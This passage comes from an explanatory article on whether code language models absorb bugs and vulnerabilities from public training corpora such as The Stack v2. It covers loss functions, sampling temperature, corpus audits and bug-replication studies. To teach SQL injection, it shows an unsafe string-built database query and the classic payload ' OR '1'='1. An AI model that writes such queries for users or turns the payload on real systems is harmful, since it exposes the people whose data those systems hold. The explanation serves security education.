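# Do code-trained language models learn bugs and vulnerabilities from their training data, and can they unlearn them?

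## What does it mean for a language model to learn a bug?

A large language model continues text, such as a sentence or a computer program, by assigning a probability to every possible next piece, adding one to the end, and repeating. Models that write code learn from huge collections of existing source code, mostly from public repositories, where programmers store and share their projects online. An early example is Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first versions of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that Codex was trained on Python files from 54 million repositories on the hosting site GitHub. The researchers filtered the files down to 159 gigabytes by removing those that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, but none of these filters checked whether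 the code worked.

Public code contains bugs and vulnerabilities. A bug is an error that makes a program behave differently from what its author intended. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do harm. Whether a model learns them depends primarily on what training optimises.

### The training objective

A model handles text as tokens, short chunks that are often smaller than a word. For example, the name DEEPSEEK splits into D, EEP, SEE and K (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). Chen and colleagues added tokens for runs of spaces, which code uses for indentation, and could then represent code with about 30% fewer tokens.

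Training consists mostly of next-token prediction. The model receives a stretch of text from its training corpus (the collection of code and text that it learns from) and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training software compares this with the token that does come next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the real token would have got a higher probability. The quantity that this process drives down is the cross-entropy loss, which Kalai and colleagues write as

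$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log \hat{p}(x)]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of text in the corpus and $\hat{p}$ is the model's distribution. The loss on a passage drawn from the corpus is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. If the model gives a passage probability 1, the loss is 0; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6.

The formula contains only the corpus and the model's probabilities. It has no term for whether a program compiles, returns the right answer or withstands an attack, so a passage with a security hole counts as much as one without. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2021 that a model with this objective will generate code "as similar as possible to its training distribution".

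This first and largest stage is pretraining, and it produces a base model. Next comes fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning as adjusting the model to reproduce example answers that people have picked or written, so it still rewards matching a set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and a reward signal scores them. If the reward depends on passing tests, correctness becomes part of the objective, but security does only if somebody adds it to the reward. Kalai and colleagues show that GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning. The argument from the loss function therefore holds most strictly for base models, and more loosely for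 the assistants that people use.

### One database lookup, worked through

Suppose a web application has to look up a user by name. It keeps its users in a database and sends queries in SQL, the standard database language. A Python programmer might write the lookup in either of these ways:

```python
# the name pasted into the query text
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

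# the name passed separately, as a parameter
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Both return Alice's record when the name is Alice. In the pasted version, though, the database receives a single string and can't tell which part the programmer wrote and which part a visitor typed. This causes a bug when a visitor is called O'Brien, because the apostrophe ends the quoted name too early. It also creates a vulnerability, because a visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` makes the condition true for every row, and the query returns every user. This line of code has both problems, but code often has only one of them. A function that adds up the wrong column has a bug, but it may be of no use to an attacker. A page that shows any invoice to anyone who guesses its number is vulnerable, though it may work just as its author intended.

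Programmers call the flaw in the pasted version SQL injection. It is listed as CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the public catalogue of software weakness types run by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *CWE-89* page describes the entries as weaknesses "that can become vulnerabilities", so a CWE number identifies a kind of mistake rather than a flaw in one particular product. Under MITRE's definition, which the University of Bamberg's *CWE-89* page reproduces, a program has this weakness if it passes outside input to the database in a way that may cause the database to read it as SQL instead of ordinary data. SQL injection ranked second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before.

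Now suppose the corpus contains 100 passages that arrive at this lookup in much the same way, and that 30 of them paste the name in. The choice comes down to roughly one token: after `name = ` comes either a quotation mark or a question mark. If the model gives the pasted form probability $q$, its average loss at this point is

$$L(q) = -0.3 \log q - 0.7 \log (1-q)$$

which is lowest at exactly $q = 0.3$, where it comes to 0.61. Imagine a model that had somehow settled on the safe form and gave pasting only 1%. Its loss would be 1.39, more than twice as high, and further training on this corpus would push it back towards 30%. Kalai and colleagues make the general version of this argument. If scaling a group of the model's probabilities up or down would lower the loss, the model has not reached a minimum, so base models tend to end up calibrated to their corpus. For errors that are already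 in the training data they use the old label "garbage in, garbage out", and they consider the statistics of it too self-evident to need a formal treatment.

How often the pasted form then comes out depends on decoding, the procedure that picks a token from the probabilities. Its main setting is the temperature $T$. In the form that Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, give (slightly rearranged here), each probability goes to the power $1/T$ and the results then go back to a sum of one:

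$$P_T(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x)^{1/T}}$$

At temperature 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged, so it produces the flaw 30% of the time. At 0.8, the rate is $0.3^{1.25} / (0.3^{1.25} + 0.7^{1.25})$, or about 26%. In the limit of temperature zero, the model always chooses the more likely form, so the flaw never appears. With 60 unsafe passages instead of 30, the flaw would be the more likely form, and the model would produce it every time at temperature zero.

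| Unsafe passages per 100 | T = 1 | T = 0.8 | T = 0.2 | Always the likelier form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 26% | 1.4% | 0% |
| 60 | 60% | 62% | 88% | 100% |

Even a model that matches its corpus perfectly may produce flaws at a different rate, because sampling at a low temperature makes the corpus's most common coding choices even more common in the output. Low temperatures are usually recommended for code, according to *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026).

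Measurements on real models fit this picture in part. Lee and colleagues tested eight older and fairly small models (1 to 16 billion parameters) and found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the share of secure code by 38 percentage points on average. For the unmodified CodeLlama 7B, it rose from 42% to 79%. They attribute the increase to the insecure form often being the more likely one, so that always choosing the more likely form amplified it. This can't fully explain CodeLlama's result if there are only two forms to choose from. If 58% of the answers are unsafe at temperature 0, the unsafe form is at least as likely as the safe one in each of those cases. Sampling at temperature 1 could then make at most half of them safe, a gain of 29 points, but the model gained 37. Perhaps several safe forms share the remaining probability, each of them less likely than the single unsafe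 one. Or perhaps the checking tools detect fewer flaws in less conventional code.

*DeepGuard* (2026) presents a method for fine-tuning models to write secure code and reports the opposite result for a model trained this way. The model's output was 93.2% secure at temperature 0.1 and 88.7% secure at 0.8, as one would expect once the safe form has become more likely than the unsafe one.

A model writing a real program makes this kind of choice many times. If it makes ten independent choices, each with a 0.3 chance of a flaw, the chance of at least one flaw is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97%. Independence is a strong assumption, because once a pasted query is in its context, the model may well write more in the same style. If all ten choices always went the same way, the chance of any flaw would be 30%, but an affected program would have ten flaws. The expected number of flaws is three in both cases.

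### Memorised bug, insecure habit, context copying

When a model writes the pasted lookup, the claim that "it learned this from its training data" could mean at least two things, and it could also be false.

The model may have a memorised bug, a specific piece of flawed training code that it can reproduce word for word. It may have an insecure habit, a general tendency to paste names into queries, whatever the table. Or it may be context copying, which means continuing a pattern from the programmer's open project, where other queries already have names pasted into them. These problems need different remedies. Deleting one file from the corpus might remove a memorised bug but leave the habit, and changing the corpus may do little about a flaw copied from the prompt.

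The model may also have simply made a mistake. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model will make certain kinds of error even if its training data contains none. A flaw in the output is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a flaw in the training data.

Context copying is the easiest of these to isolate, because if the model is fixed and only the prompt changes, any difference in the output can be attributed to the prompt. Chen and colleagues gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by three worked examples. The examples were correct in one condition and contained subtle bugs in the other. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with the size of the model.

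To show that a model has memorised a bug, one has to know whether the buggy code was in its training corpus. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) sorts pairs of a real bug and its fix by whether the corpus contained the bug, the fix, both or neither. If a model reproduces bugs more often when the corpus contained them, this links the bugs to the training data. The method needs an open corpus, which few models have. Among the 50 best models on one coding leaderboard, Al-Kaswan and colleagues found two with open training data, both versions of StarCoder2. The evidence is also correlational, because a bug that is in the corpus may simply be a more natural mistake that a model would make anyway.

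A counterfactual test gets around much of that problem. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, compared a model trained on certain functions with an earlier version not yet trained on them. A function counted as memorised only if the later version reproduced it and the earlier one did not. They chose functions with distinctive logic, such as hard-coded business rules, and ran each original and the model's version on the same inputs to compare their behaviour. For between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions, the model produced code that behaved the same but was worded differently. A search for matching text missed more than 90% of the functions that the behavioural test flagged.

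Chen and colleagues earlier reported a more reassuring result, that under 0.1% of Codex's output was identical to training code and that those cases were common expressions repeated throughout the corpus. But a text comparison can't detect code copied in different words. Meeus and colleagues weren't looking for flaws, so their percentages aren't a rate of memorised bugs. Their results do show that a model can retain the logic of a specific function without its text, which makes the line between a memorised bug and a habit blurrier than the definitions suggest.

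When the training data is secret, researchers rely on indirect evidence of memorisation. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) make small changes to a prompt that a human reader would ignore, then measure how far the model's performance falls. They expect a sharp fall if the model memorised the material and a gradual one if it learned a general pattern. As they acknowledge, a sharp fall can also mean that the model never understood the problem well, so the test can suggest memorisation but not prove it.

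An insecure habit is harder to establish because it has no single source. The flaw should recur across many prompts with new names and tasks, without flawed code in the context, and survive small rewordings. The best test would be to train the same model on corpora with different shares of unsafe code and see whether its flaw rate on new tasks changes with that share, but this is also the most expensive experiment. Testing whether a model has acquired a *secure* habit is cheaper. *DeepGuard* tests its models on four CWE types that the security training left out.

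### How researchers count flaws

All of these comparisons depend on being able to tell flawed code from sound code. The easiest way is to use a static analyser, a program that searches code for known flaw patterns without running it. For the lookup above, it would flag a query built by joining strings. Static analysers can check thousands of files quickly, but they find only flaws that match their patterns. Lee and colleagues list imprecision, false alarms and trouble with flaws that depend on context as weaknesses. The invoice page has a flaw of the last kind, because no line in it is wrong but a check is missing. When Lee and colleagues prepared their own training data, they were left with 17,907 snippets that the tools had flagged as potentially vulnerable, and three security experts spent three weeks reviewing them. Static analysers can also give wrong results for models that have had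 security training.

Functional tests run the code and check its answers. The best-known set is HumanEval, from Chen and colleagues, with 164 hand-written problems and 7.7 tests per problem on average. The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes every test. With $n$ generated samples, of which $c$ pass, the estimate for one problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

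which for $k = 1$ is just $c/n$. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval on the first attempt, and *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* puts the best models of 2025 above 95%. That is real progress on bugs, at least in short functions, but it says little about vulnerabilities. The pasted lookup passes any functional test that uses ordinary names. In the benchmark that *DeepGuard* uses, the tests for the SQL tasks create a small database and check its contents after the code has run, and a pasted query would get through. The benchmark's users therefore run a static analyser as well.

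A security test runs the program and attacks it. For the lookup, it would send `' OR '1'='1` as the name and check that no records come back. A successful attack leaves little doubt that the program is vulnerable, but a program that passes may still be open to an attack that nobody wrote a test for. The tests also need code that runs, which takes work. That same benchmark uses a lightweight database in place of a full database system so that programs execute reliably.

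A program that does nothing would survive most attacks and pass a static analyser. *DeepGuard* describes a milder case, in which a model made a visitor's name safe to show on a web page but left out the paragraph tags that the task required. This code still counts as a success in a plain security rate. *DeepGuard* therefore also reports the share of code that is both secure and passes its functional tests. For the model whose code was 93.2% secure at temperature 0.1, that share was 80.7%.

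## How much flawed code is in the training data?

Nobody outside the companies behind the leading commercial models can say how much flawed code is in their training data, because the companies don't disclose it. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, point out that even developers who publish their models' weights, such as those of Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, have not released the training data. Researchers therefore audit open corpora, above all The Stack and its successor, The Stack v2. BigCode, a research collaboration run by the companies ServiceNow and Hugging Face, built both and trained the StarCoder2 models on The Stack v2. These corpora are probably a fair guide to public code as a whole, but commercial developers may filter more strictly or add private code, and outsiders can't check.

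### Building a public code corpus

For the first version of *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) took the names of 221 million GitHub repositories from a public log of activity on the site between 2015 and March 2022. They managed to download 137 million of them. These held 51.8 billion files, but only about a tenth were distinct because programmers often copy each other's files. They then kept only code under a permissive licence, which puts few conditions on reuse. This ruled out most of the collection, because more than 80% of the repositories had no licence that their software could detect. They were left with 3.1 terabytes of code in 30 programming languages.

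They also removed near-duplicates. The usual measure of how alike two files are is the Jaccard similarity

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words, or short runs of words, in the two files. Identical files score 1 and files with nothing in common score 0. Kocetkov and colleagues treated files above 0.85 as copies of each other, which removed 38.6% of the permissively licensed files. Small models that they trained on the reduced set did better on coding tests.

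For The Stack v2, Lozhkov and colleagues started from a September 2023 copy of Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code. They took the latest version of each GitHub repository's main branch, and this time included code with no licence as well as permissively licensed code. Their filters removed machine-generated files and files with very long lines, few letters or a lot of encoded data. A malware scan removed another 59,442 files, or 0.009% of the total, but it was designed to find code written to do harm, not accidental flaws such as a login page open to SQL injection. Like the filters for Codex, these steps did not test whether the code was correct or secure.

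Deduplication can even remove a fix. Suppose a programmer repairs a flaw in a 500-token file by changing one token. The Stack v2 compares runs of five tokens, and the change affects five of the file's 496 runs. If all the runs are different, the old and new versions share 491 runs out of 501, a similarity of 0.98. This is above the threshold of 0.7, so the software treats the two versions as duplicates and keeps only one. It keeps the copy from the repository with more stars and forks (GitHub's signs of popularity) and uses the date only to break ties. This helps when the more popular repository has the repaired version, but discards the repair when that repository has the old one.

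Some flawed code also appears with its correction. Pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code, show the code before and after the change. They make up about 2% of the training tokens for the largest StarCoder2 model.

### Why old flaws survive their fixes

Training data that includes only the latest version of each repository can still include flaws that people have already fixed elsewhere, because projects copy files from each other. Suppose project A publishes a file containing the pasted database lookup, project B copies the file, and A repairs it a year later. Nothing updates B's copy, so B's latest version still has the flaw. Reid, Eng and colleagues (2021), in *Tracing Vulnerable Code Lineage*, set out to find such copies across almost all open-source code. Researchers now use the term "orphan vulnerability" for a known flaw that has been fixed in the original but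 remains in a copy.

Copies of flawed code are often fixed late or never. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (2026) cites a median delay of 27 weeks before a patch reaches other variants of a copied file. It also cites a study of npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, which found 6,292 packages that contain another package without declaring it. Of these, 207 had vulnerabilities that npm's audit tool couldn't detect. Forks, which are copies of a whole repository, have the same problem. *Did You Forkget It?* (2025) found that many easy-to-fix vulnerabilities in forks stay open because the forks' maintainers lack time.

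An unpatched copy isn't always dangerous to its users. The maintainer of one version of the Linux kernel for ARM processors told the same researchers that flaws in the x86 code didn't affect that project, even though it contained the code. But a model trained on that code learns from it whether or not anyone runs it.

### Tracing The Stack v2 to later versions

*Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) measured how much of this old code reached The Stack v2. Git, the version-control system that GitHub repositories use, gives every version of a file a fingerprint calculated from its contents, so identical files have identical fingerprints in every repository. Jahanshahi and Mockus looked up the corpus's fingerprints in World of Code, a research archive with more than 26 billion file versions from nearly all public repositories. For each file in the corpus, they checked whether anyone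 had replaced that version with a newer one in any of those repositories.

Programmers attach a short message to each change they save (a commit). If the message contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "error", the researchers counted the old version of the code as buggy. If it contained a CVE number, they counted the old version as vulnerable. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, unlike a CWE number, identifies one publicly listed flaw in a particular product.

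| | Full Stack v2 | Smaller, deduplicated version |
|---|---|---|
| File versions | 582.9 million | 87.2 million |
| Have a newer version somewhere | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Share of those that a bug fix replaced | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Nobody has changed since creation | 58% | 53% |

About 3% of files in the full version of the corpus and 1.5% in the smaller one, or roughly 17 million and 1.3 million files, have a known bug fix elsewhere. These estimates come from multiplying the second and third rows, and they are rough because one percentage comes from a sample of files and the other from a sample of commits.

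Jahanshahi and Mockus searched the whole of the smaller version of the corpus for known vulnerabilities. They found 19,944 files, about one in 4,400, with a newer version that fixes a known CVE. The fixes covered 6,947 different CVEs. Half of the commits that updated files in the corpus were made by June 2020, three years before the archive snapshot that BigCode used. Jahanshahi and Mockus propose automatically replacing the old files with their newer versions.

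The method both overcounts and undercounts flawed files. When the researchers checked 20 of the supposed bug fixes by hand, three weren't clearly fixes, and with so small a sample the true error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 38%. A commit that repairs a vulnerability may also change tests or documentation, and the method counts every file in the commit. But it misses any fix whose commit message doesn't use the expected words. It also can't find a flaw that nobody has fixed, which matters a great deal because more than half of the files have never changed. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that such files are mostly unused and untested, though they say this is an inference. On balance, the CVE count seems to understate the amount of vulnerable code in the corpus.

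### What static analysers find

A static analyser can look for flaws that nobody has fixed yet. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) ran one, Semgrep, on 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, then retrained a model without the functions it flagged. They used 686 rules, 582 of them about security. Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the functions, and another 0.84% weren't valid Python.

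Most of the flags had little to do with security. About 53% of the problems were breaches of good practice, most often opening a file without stating its text encoding. Security problems affected 20% of the flagged functions, or about 1% of all functions (44,000). Correctness problems, the category closest to bugs, affected about 6% of the flagged functions, or 0.3% of all functions. That figure understates the number of bugs, since a pattern search can't check whether a function does what it is supposed to do.

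The five commonest types of security flaw were:

- CWE-502, rebuilding program objects from untrusted stored data, which can let an attacker run code. This alone was 24% of the security flaws.
- CWE-89, SQL injection.
- CWE-95, running text from outside as if it were part of the program.
- CWE-78, passing outside text into an operating-system command.
- CWE-327, using a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm, such as the old hash function MD5.

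Two of the researchers checked 400 of Semgrep's flags by hand and found 97.75% of them correct. So the flags are reliable, but the check did not measure how many flaws Semgrep missed. The sample was also tidier than the full corpus, because Improta and colleagues kept only fairly short functions with a written description of at least ten words.

In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran Bandit, which checks Python code only for security problems, on 113,811 functions from CodeSearchNet, an older collection of GitHub code. It flagged 6,965 of them, or about 6%, less than the 10 to 15% the researchers had expected. The flagged problems included the use of MD5, passwords written into the code and SQL queries built from strings. Xia and Alalfi didn't check the flags by hand and acknowledge that some are false alarms.

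Bandit found six times as many security flaws as Semgrep, partly because the two tools classify security flaws differently. For example, Xia and Alalfi list web requests with no time limit, which can leave a program hanging forever, among the flaws Bandit found. Semgrep puts them in its good-practice category, where they were one of the most frequent problems. The collections differ too, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

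A much higher figure comes from *An Empirical Study of Code Smells in Transformer-based Code Generation Techniques* (Siddiq, Majumder and colleagues, 2022). According to Improta and colleagues, that study ran the analyser Pylint on three Python datasets and found problems in 39% to 97% of the functions. But Pylint also checks style, and the most frequent problems were bad indentation and lines that were too long. Improta and colleagues had run all their code through an automatic formatter first, which ruled out these problems.

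| Study | Tool | Functions | Flagged | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improta and colleagues | Semgrep | 4.4 million | 4.98% (about 1% for security) | No text encoding given |
| Xia and Alalfi | Bandit | 113,811 | 6% | Security patterns, including missing time limits |
| Siddiq and colleagues | Pylint | 117,000 to 251,000 per dataset | 39–97% | Indentation, long lines |

For vulnerabilities, then, the useful range is about 1% to 6% of Python functions, and these audits give no figure for other languages. Even 1% can matter more than it seems to, because most functions never touch a database or a password and so can't be insecure in these ways. Suppose one function in 100 builds a database query, and one function in 400 builds one unsafely. Only 0.25% of the corpus has the flaw, but a model that matches the corpus would write the unsafe form in 25% of its queries. What a model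 learns depends on the second percentage, which audits that divide by all functions don't measure.

### AI-written code coming back

Public repositories now contain a good deal of model-written code, and the next training corpus will include it. The Stack v2 excludes files with a phrase such as "automatically generated" in their first five lines, but most AI-written code probably has no such notice. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) searched GitHub in February 2024 for comments crediting an AI tool and found 82,413 files, which it describes as a fraction of the real number.

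In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) give a better estimate of how much code AI writes. They took human-written Python functions, had one model describe each in English and had a second model write a new function from the description. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. Given one function of each kind, it picks out the AI-written one about 96% of the time. They estimate that by December 2024, AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions that American contributors added on GitHub, compared with 24.3% in Germany and 11.7% in China. For 2020, before capable coding assistants existed, the same method gives an American share of about zero, as it should.

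*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar figures for the share of AI-written files in the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, from 25% in Java to 45% in TypeScript, but its evidence is much weaker. On a test set that was half human and half AI, its detector was right only 72% of the time, and the published scores imply that the detector labels about 29% of human-written files as AI. It could therefore give a figure as high as the one for Java even for a collection with no AI code. The paper also reports near-identical insecure templates in unrelated projects, which would be a worrying sign that models spread flaws, but this finding depends on the same detector.

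Counting the traces left by coding agents, which are tools that edit a project by themselves, avoids the guesswork but misses a lot because some popular tools leave no mark on commits. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched World of Code for such traces and found about 315,000 projects with at least one AI-attributed commit between December 2025 and April 2026. Within those projects, the AI share of commits, excluding routine bots, rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March. These shares are lower bounds. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a separate estimate that 22% to 29% of more than 120,000 repositories had adopted coding agents by February 2026, but this is a share of projects, not of code.

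AI-written code is certainly returning to the sources of training corpora, but it is much less clear whether it makes them worse. Khosravani and Mockus looked at which change to a file came just before a human bug fix. If AI commits caused bugs at the average rate, they should make up about the same share of these changes as of all commits. For three agents, their share was only 0.33 to 0.56 times that. This is evidence against the idea that AI commits introduce more bugs, but it covers only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed, and it doesn't separate vulnerabilities from other bugs.

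Laboratory experiments give more reason for concern. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) repeatedly fine-tuned small code models on their own output, and every version ended up solving fewer programming problems than at the start. Discarding code that failed to compile or broke simple quality rules kept the output runnable and sometimes slowed the decline. When the model judged its own code instead, it accepted more and more code while the share of correct answers fell. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) likewise found that errors accumulated over ten generations of retraining. Both experiments repeatedly trained models on model-written code, while a real corpus also contains decades of human code and whatever corrections people made before publishing. The experiments make the feedback loop plausible, but they don't show how fast it runs on GitHub, and neither measured whether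 security flaws build up.

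## Do models reproduce particular bugs from their training data?

A direct way to find out is to take a line that a programmer got wrong and later corrected, give a model the code above it, and see what the model writes next. Here is one such line, from a Java function that compares two paths, `p1` and `p2`, and needs an iterator (an object that steps through a path) for each of them:

```java
PathIterator iterator1 = p1.getPathIterator(null);
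PathIterator iterator2 = p1.getPathIterator(null);  // should be p2
```

The function compares `p1` with itself. Presumably the programmer copied the first line and forgot to change the second `p1`. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 the code before the faulty line, and it made the same mistake. The model may have memorised the bug, because the project is public. But the mistake is also easy to make, so a model could make it without having seen this file.

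### Completing lines that people got wrong

In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) ran this test on a large scale with the models of the time. They started from ManySStuBs4J, a collection of 63,923 bugs from 1,000 popular Java projects, each of which a programmer had fixed by changing a single statement. Typical fixes replace a wrong variable name or call a different method. They dropped fixes that came with other changes, since a variable that exists only in the buggy version of a file could steer the model towards the bug. Removing duplicates left 16,899 pairs of bug and fix. Each model generated 64 tokens per pair, and the output counted as the bug or the fix only if it contained that version exactly, ignoring spaces.

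The largest Codex model wrote the known bug 4,452 times and the known fix 2,267 times, a ratio of 1.96. Across nine models, the ratio ranged from 1.30 to 2.10. Within each of the three model families, larger models had lower ratios, but the drop was steep in CodeGen (from 1.94 at 350 million parameters to 1.30 at 16 billion) and slight in Codex (from 2.06 to 1.96). The largest Codex was probably ten times bigger than the largest CodeGen, yet did no better than the smallest CodeGen. Every line in the test was one that a human had already got wrong, so these results don't show that two thirds of Codex's code was buggy. Codex wrote the known fix for 13% of the lines.

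In the other 10,180 cases, Codex's completion matched neither the bug nor the fix exactly. Exact matching can miss a correct line that is worded differently, so the researchers checked 401 of these completions by hand. About 90% were wrong for that place in the program, 19 were equivalent to the fix and 14 to the bug. If those proportions hold for all the unmatched completions, the ratio of bugs to fixes drops from 1.96 to about 1.75 for Codex, and from 1.30 to 1.15 for the largest CodeGen model, which the researchers checked separately. Exact matching therefore overstates the ratio somewhat, but bugs still outnumber fixes after the adjustment.

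Jesse and colleagues couldn't check whether the bugs were in the training data, because nobody had published it. All the fixes dated from February 2019 or earlier, and OpenAI collected Codex's data from 2020 on, so the researchers expected any lines that had leaked into the data to be mostly fixes. This isn't certain, though, because old versions remain in copied files.

Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on seven models, most of them newer, using 546 bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of real Java bugs. They scored each completed line by its similarity to the bug and to the fix. On average, a model wrote 151 lines that were closer to the fix and 149 that were closer to the bug, and the rest resembled neither. Across all seven models, 495 lines matched the fix exactly and 415 matched the bug exactly. The two-to-one ratio of bugs to fixes in the earlier study therefore does not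 hold in general.

The paper's best-known figure is that 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, but the paper's own table gives 415 of 1,043, or 39.8% (36.7% if one averages the seven models' percentages). The rate ranged across models from 15% for Gemma-7B to 83% for GPT-4o.

Guo and colleagues did not check the training data. They treat an exact copy as a sign of memorisation, but an exact copy of a short line is weak evidence. Their GPT-4o results provide stronger evidence. They repeated the test on ConDefects, a collection of bugs from October 2021 to September 2023, which are less likely to be in training data. The share of exact copies among GPT-4o's buggy lines fell from 83% on Defects4J to 21% on ConDefects, while Gemma-7B's hardly changed (15% and 19%). The share of exact copies among GPT-4o's correct lines also fell, from 85% to 39%. One would expect these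 drops if GPT-4o had memorised much of Defects4J, including both bugs and fixes, although the two collections also contain different kinds of code. Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, likewise report that a model completed the fixed version of a Defects4J file word for word.

### Looking the bugs up in the corpus

Al-Kaswan and colleagues took the 16,899 pairs from the Codex study and searched for them in the training corpus, which the Codex study had not done. They used models trained wholly or partly on The Stack v2: the three sizes of StarCoder2, Mellum-4B (also trained on undisclosed data) and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of code, mathematics and web text.

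Searching 68 terabytes for every line would be slow, so they used a compact record of the corpus, of the kind Marone and Van Durme (2023) proposed in *Data Portraits*. It relies on a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a piece of text, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a piece of text, it computes the positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the text was never stored. If they are all 1, it probably was, but false positives are possible because other pieces of text may have set the same bits.

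To save space, the portrait stores only consecutive, non-overlapping pieces of 50 characters, and every 50-character window of a query is checked against them. A short query can span parts of two stored pieces and match neither. A query of at least $2 \times 50 - 1 = 99$ characters always contains one whole piece, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues padded shorter lines to 99 characters with the surrounding code. The portrait of The Stack v2 takes up 90 gigabytes, which fits in a server's memory.

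| In the corpus | Pairs | Share | Average commits before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 |
| Both | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 |

The corpus contained fixes more often than bugs. Al-Kaswan and colleagues point out that a bug can enter a collection of bug-fix pairs only after someone has fixed it, and that the fixed version spreads from then on. Bugs that appeared in the corpus without their fixes had survived about three times as many commits as bugs for which neither version appeared, which gave them more time to be copied.

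The sorting into groups is less reliable than one might expect from the filter's 0.1% false positive rate, because that rate is per lookup. A 99-character query requires 50 lookups, so the chance of at least one false hit is up to $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 5%, and one hit is enough to count a line this short as found. Marone and Van Durme warn that a single match may be false and that only a chain of matches is strong evidence. In the worst case, with independent errors for bug and fix, about 580 of the 1,109 pairs in the "only the bug" row could be there by chance.

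Real matches can mislead too. If the fix changes only the end of a long line, the stored piece may cover only the part that both versions share, so a corpus with one version appears to contain both. *StarCoder* (2023), which describes an earlier model with its own portrait, notes that the tool does not try to filter out generic code, so a match may come from an unrelated file. The tool also misses copies of the bug that have a renamed variable.

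Al-Kaswan and colleagues worry that false positives could exaggerate the effect of exposure. Random false positives seem more likely to hide it, because they add lines that are not in the corpus to the groups labeled as being in it.

### What the models wrote

Each model received up to 2,048 tokens of the code above the line and wrote five completions at temperature 0.8. A completion counted only if it matched the bug or the fix exactly. In all four groups, pairs where the model wrote the bug but never the fix outnumbered pairs where it did the reverse.

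Exposure to the bug made a clear difference. StarCoder2-7B reproduced bugs most often when the corpus had only the bug, nearly as often when it had both the bug and the fix, and least often when it had neither. Exposure to the fix helped much less. StarCoder2 wrote the fix somewhat more often when the corpus had only the fix, while SmolLM3 showed little or no increase. SmolLM3 also matched either version less often than StarCoder2 did, perhaps because code made up a smaller part of its training.

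The 3-, 7- and 15-billion-parameter versions of StarCoder2 gave very similar results, which fits the Codex results better than the CodeGen ones. Hardware limited the study to models of up to 20 billion parameters, so it can't show whether the much larger commercial models behave the same way. The results also depend on which bugs are tested. In the Defects4J test, StarCoder2-15B wrote slightly more exact fixes (31) than exact bugs (27).

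### Why the fix can look likelier and still lose

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also measured the probability of each version under the models. Given the code above the line, a model assigns a probability to every token of the bug and, separately, of the fix. There are several ways to combine these probabilities into a single score, and they give different results. The table shows the share of pairs in which the fix scored higher, for StarCoder2-7B and then SmolLM3.

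| In the corpus | Lowest token probability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fix | 68%, 72% | 60%, 50% | 62%, 54% |
| Only the bug | 78%, 79% | 38%, 40% | 44%, 44% |
| Both | 73%, 77% | 49%, 46% | 51%, 49% |
| Neither | 76%, 79% | 54%, 52% | 57%, 56% |

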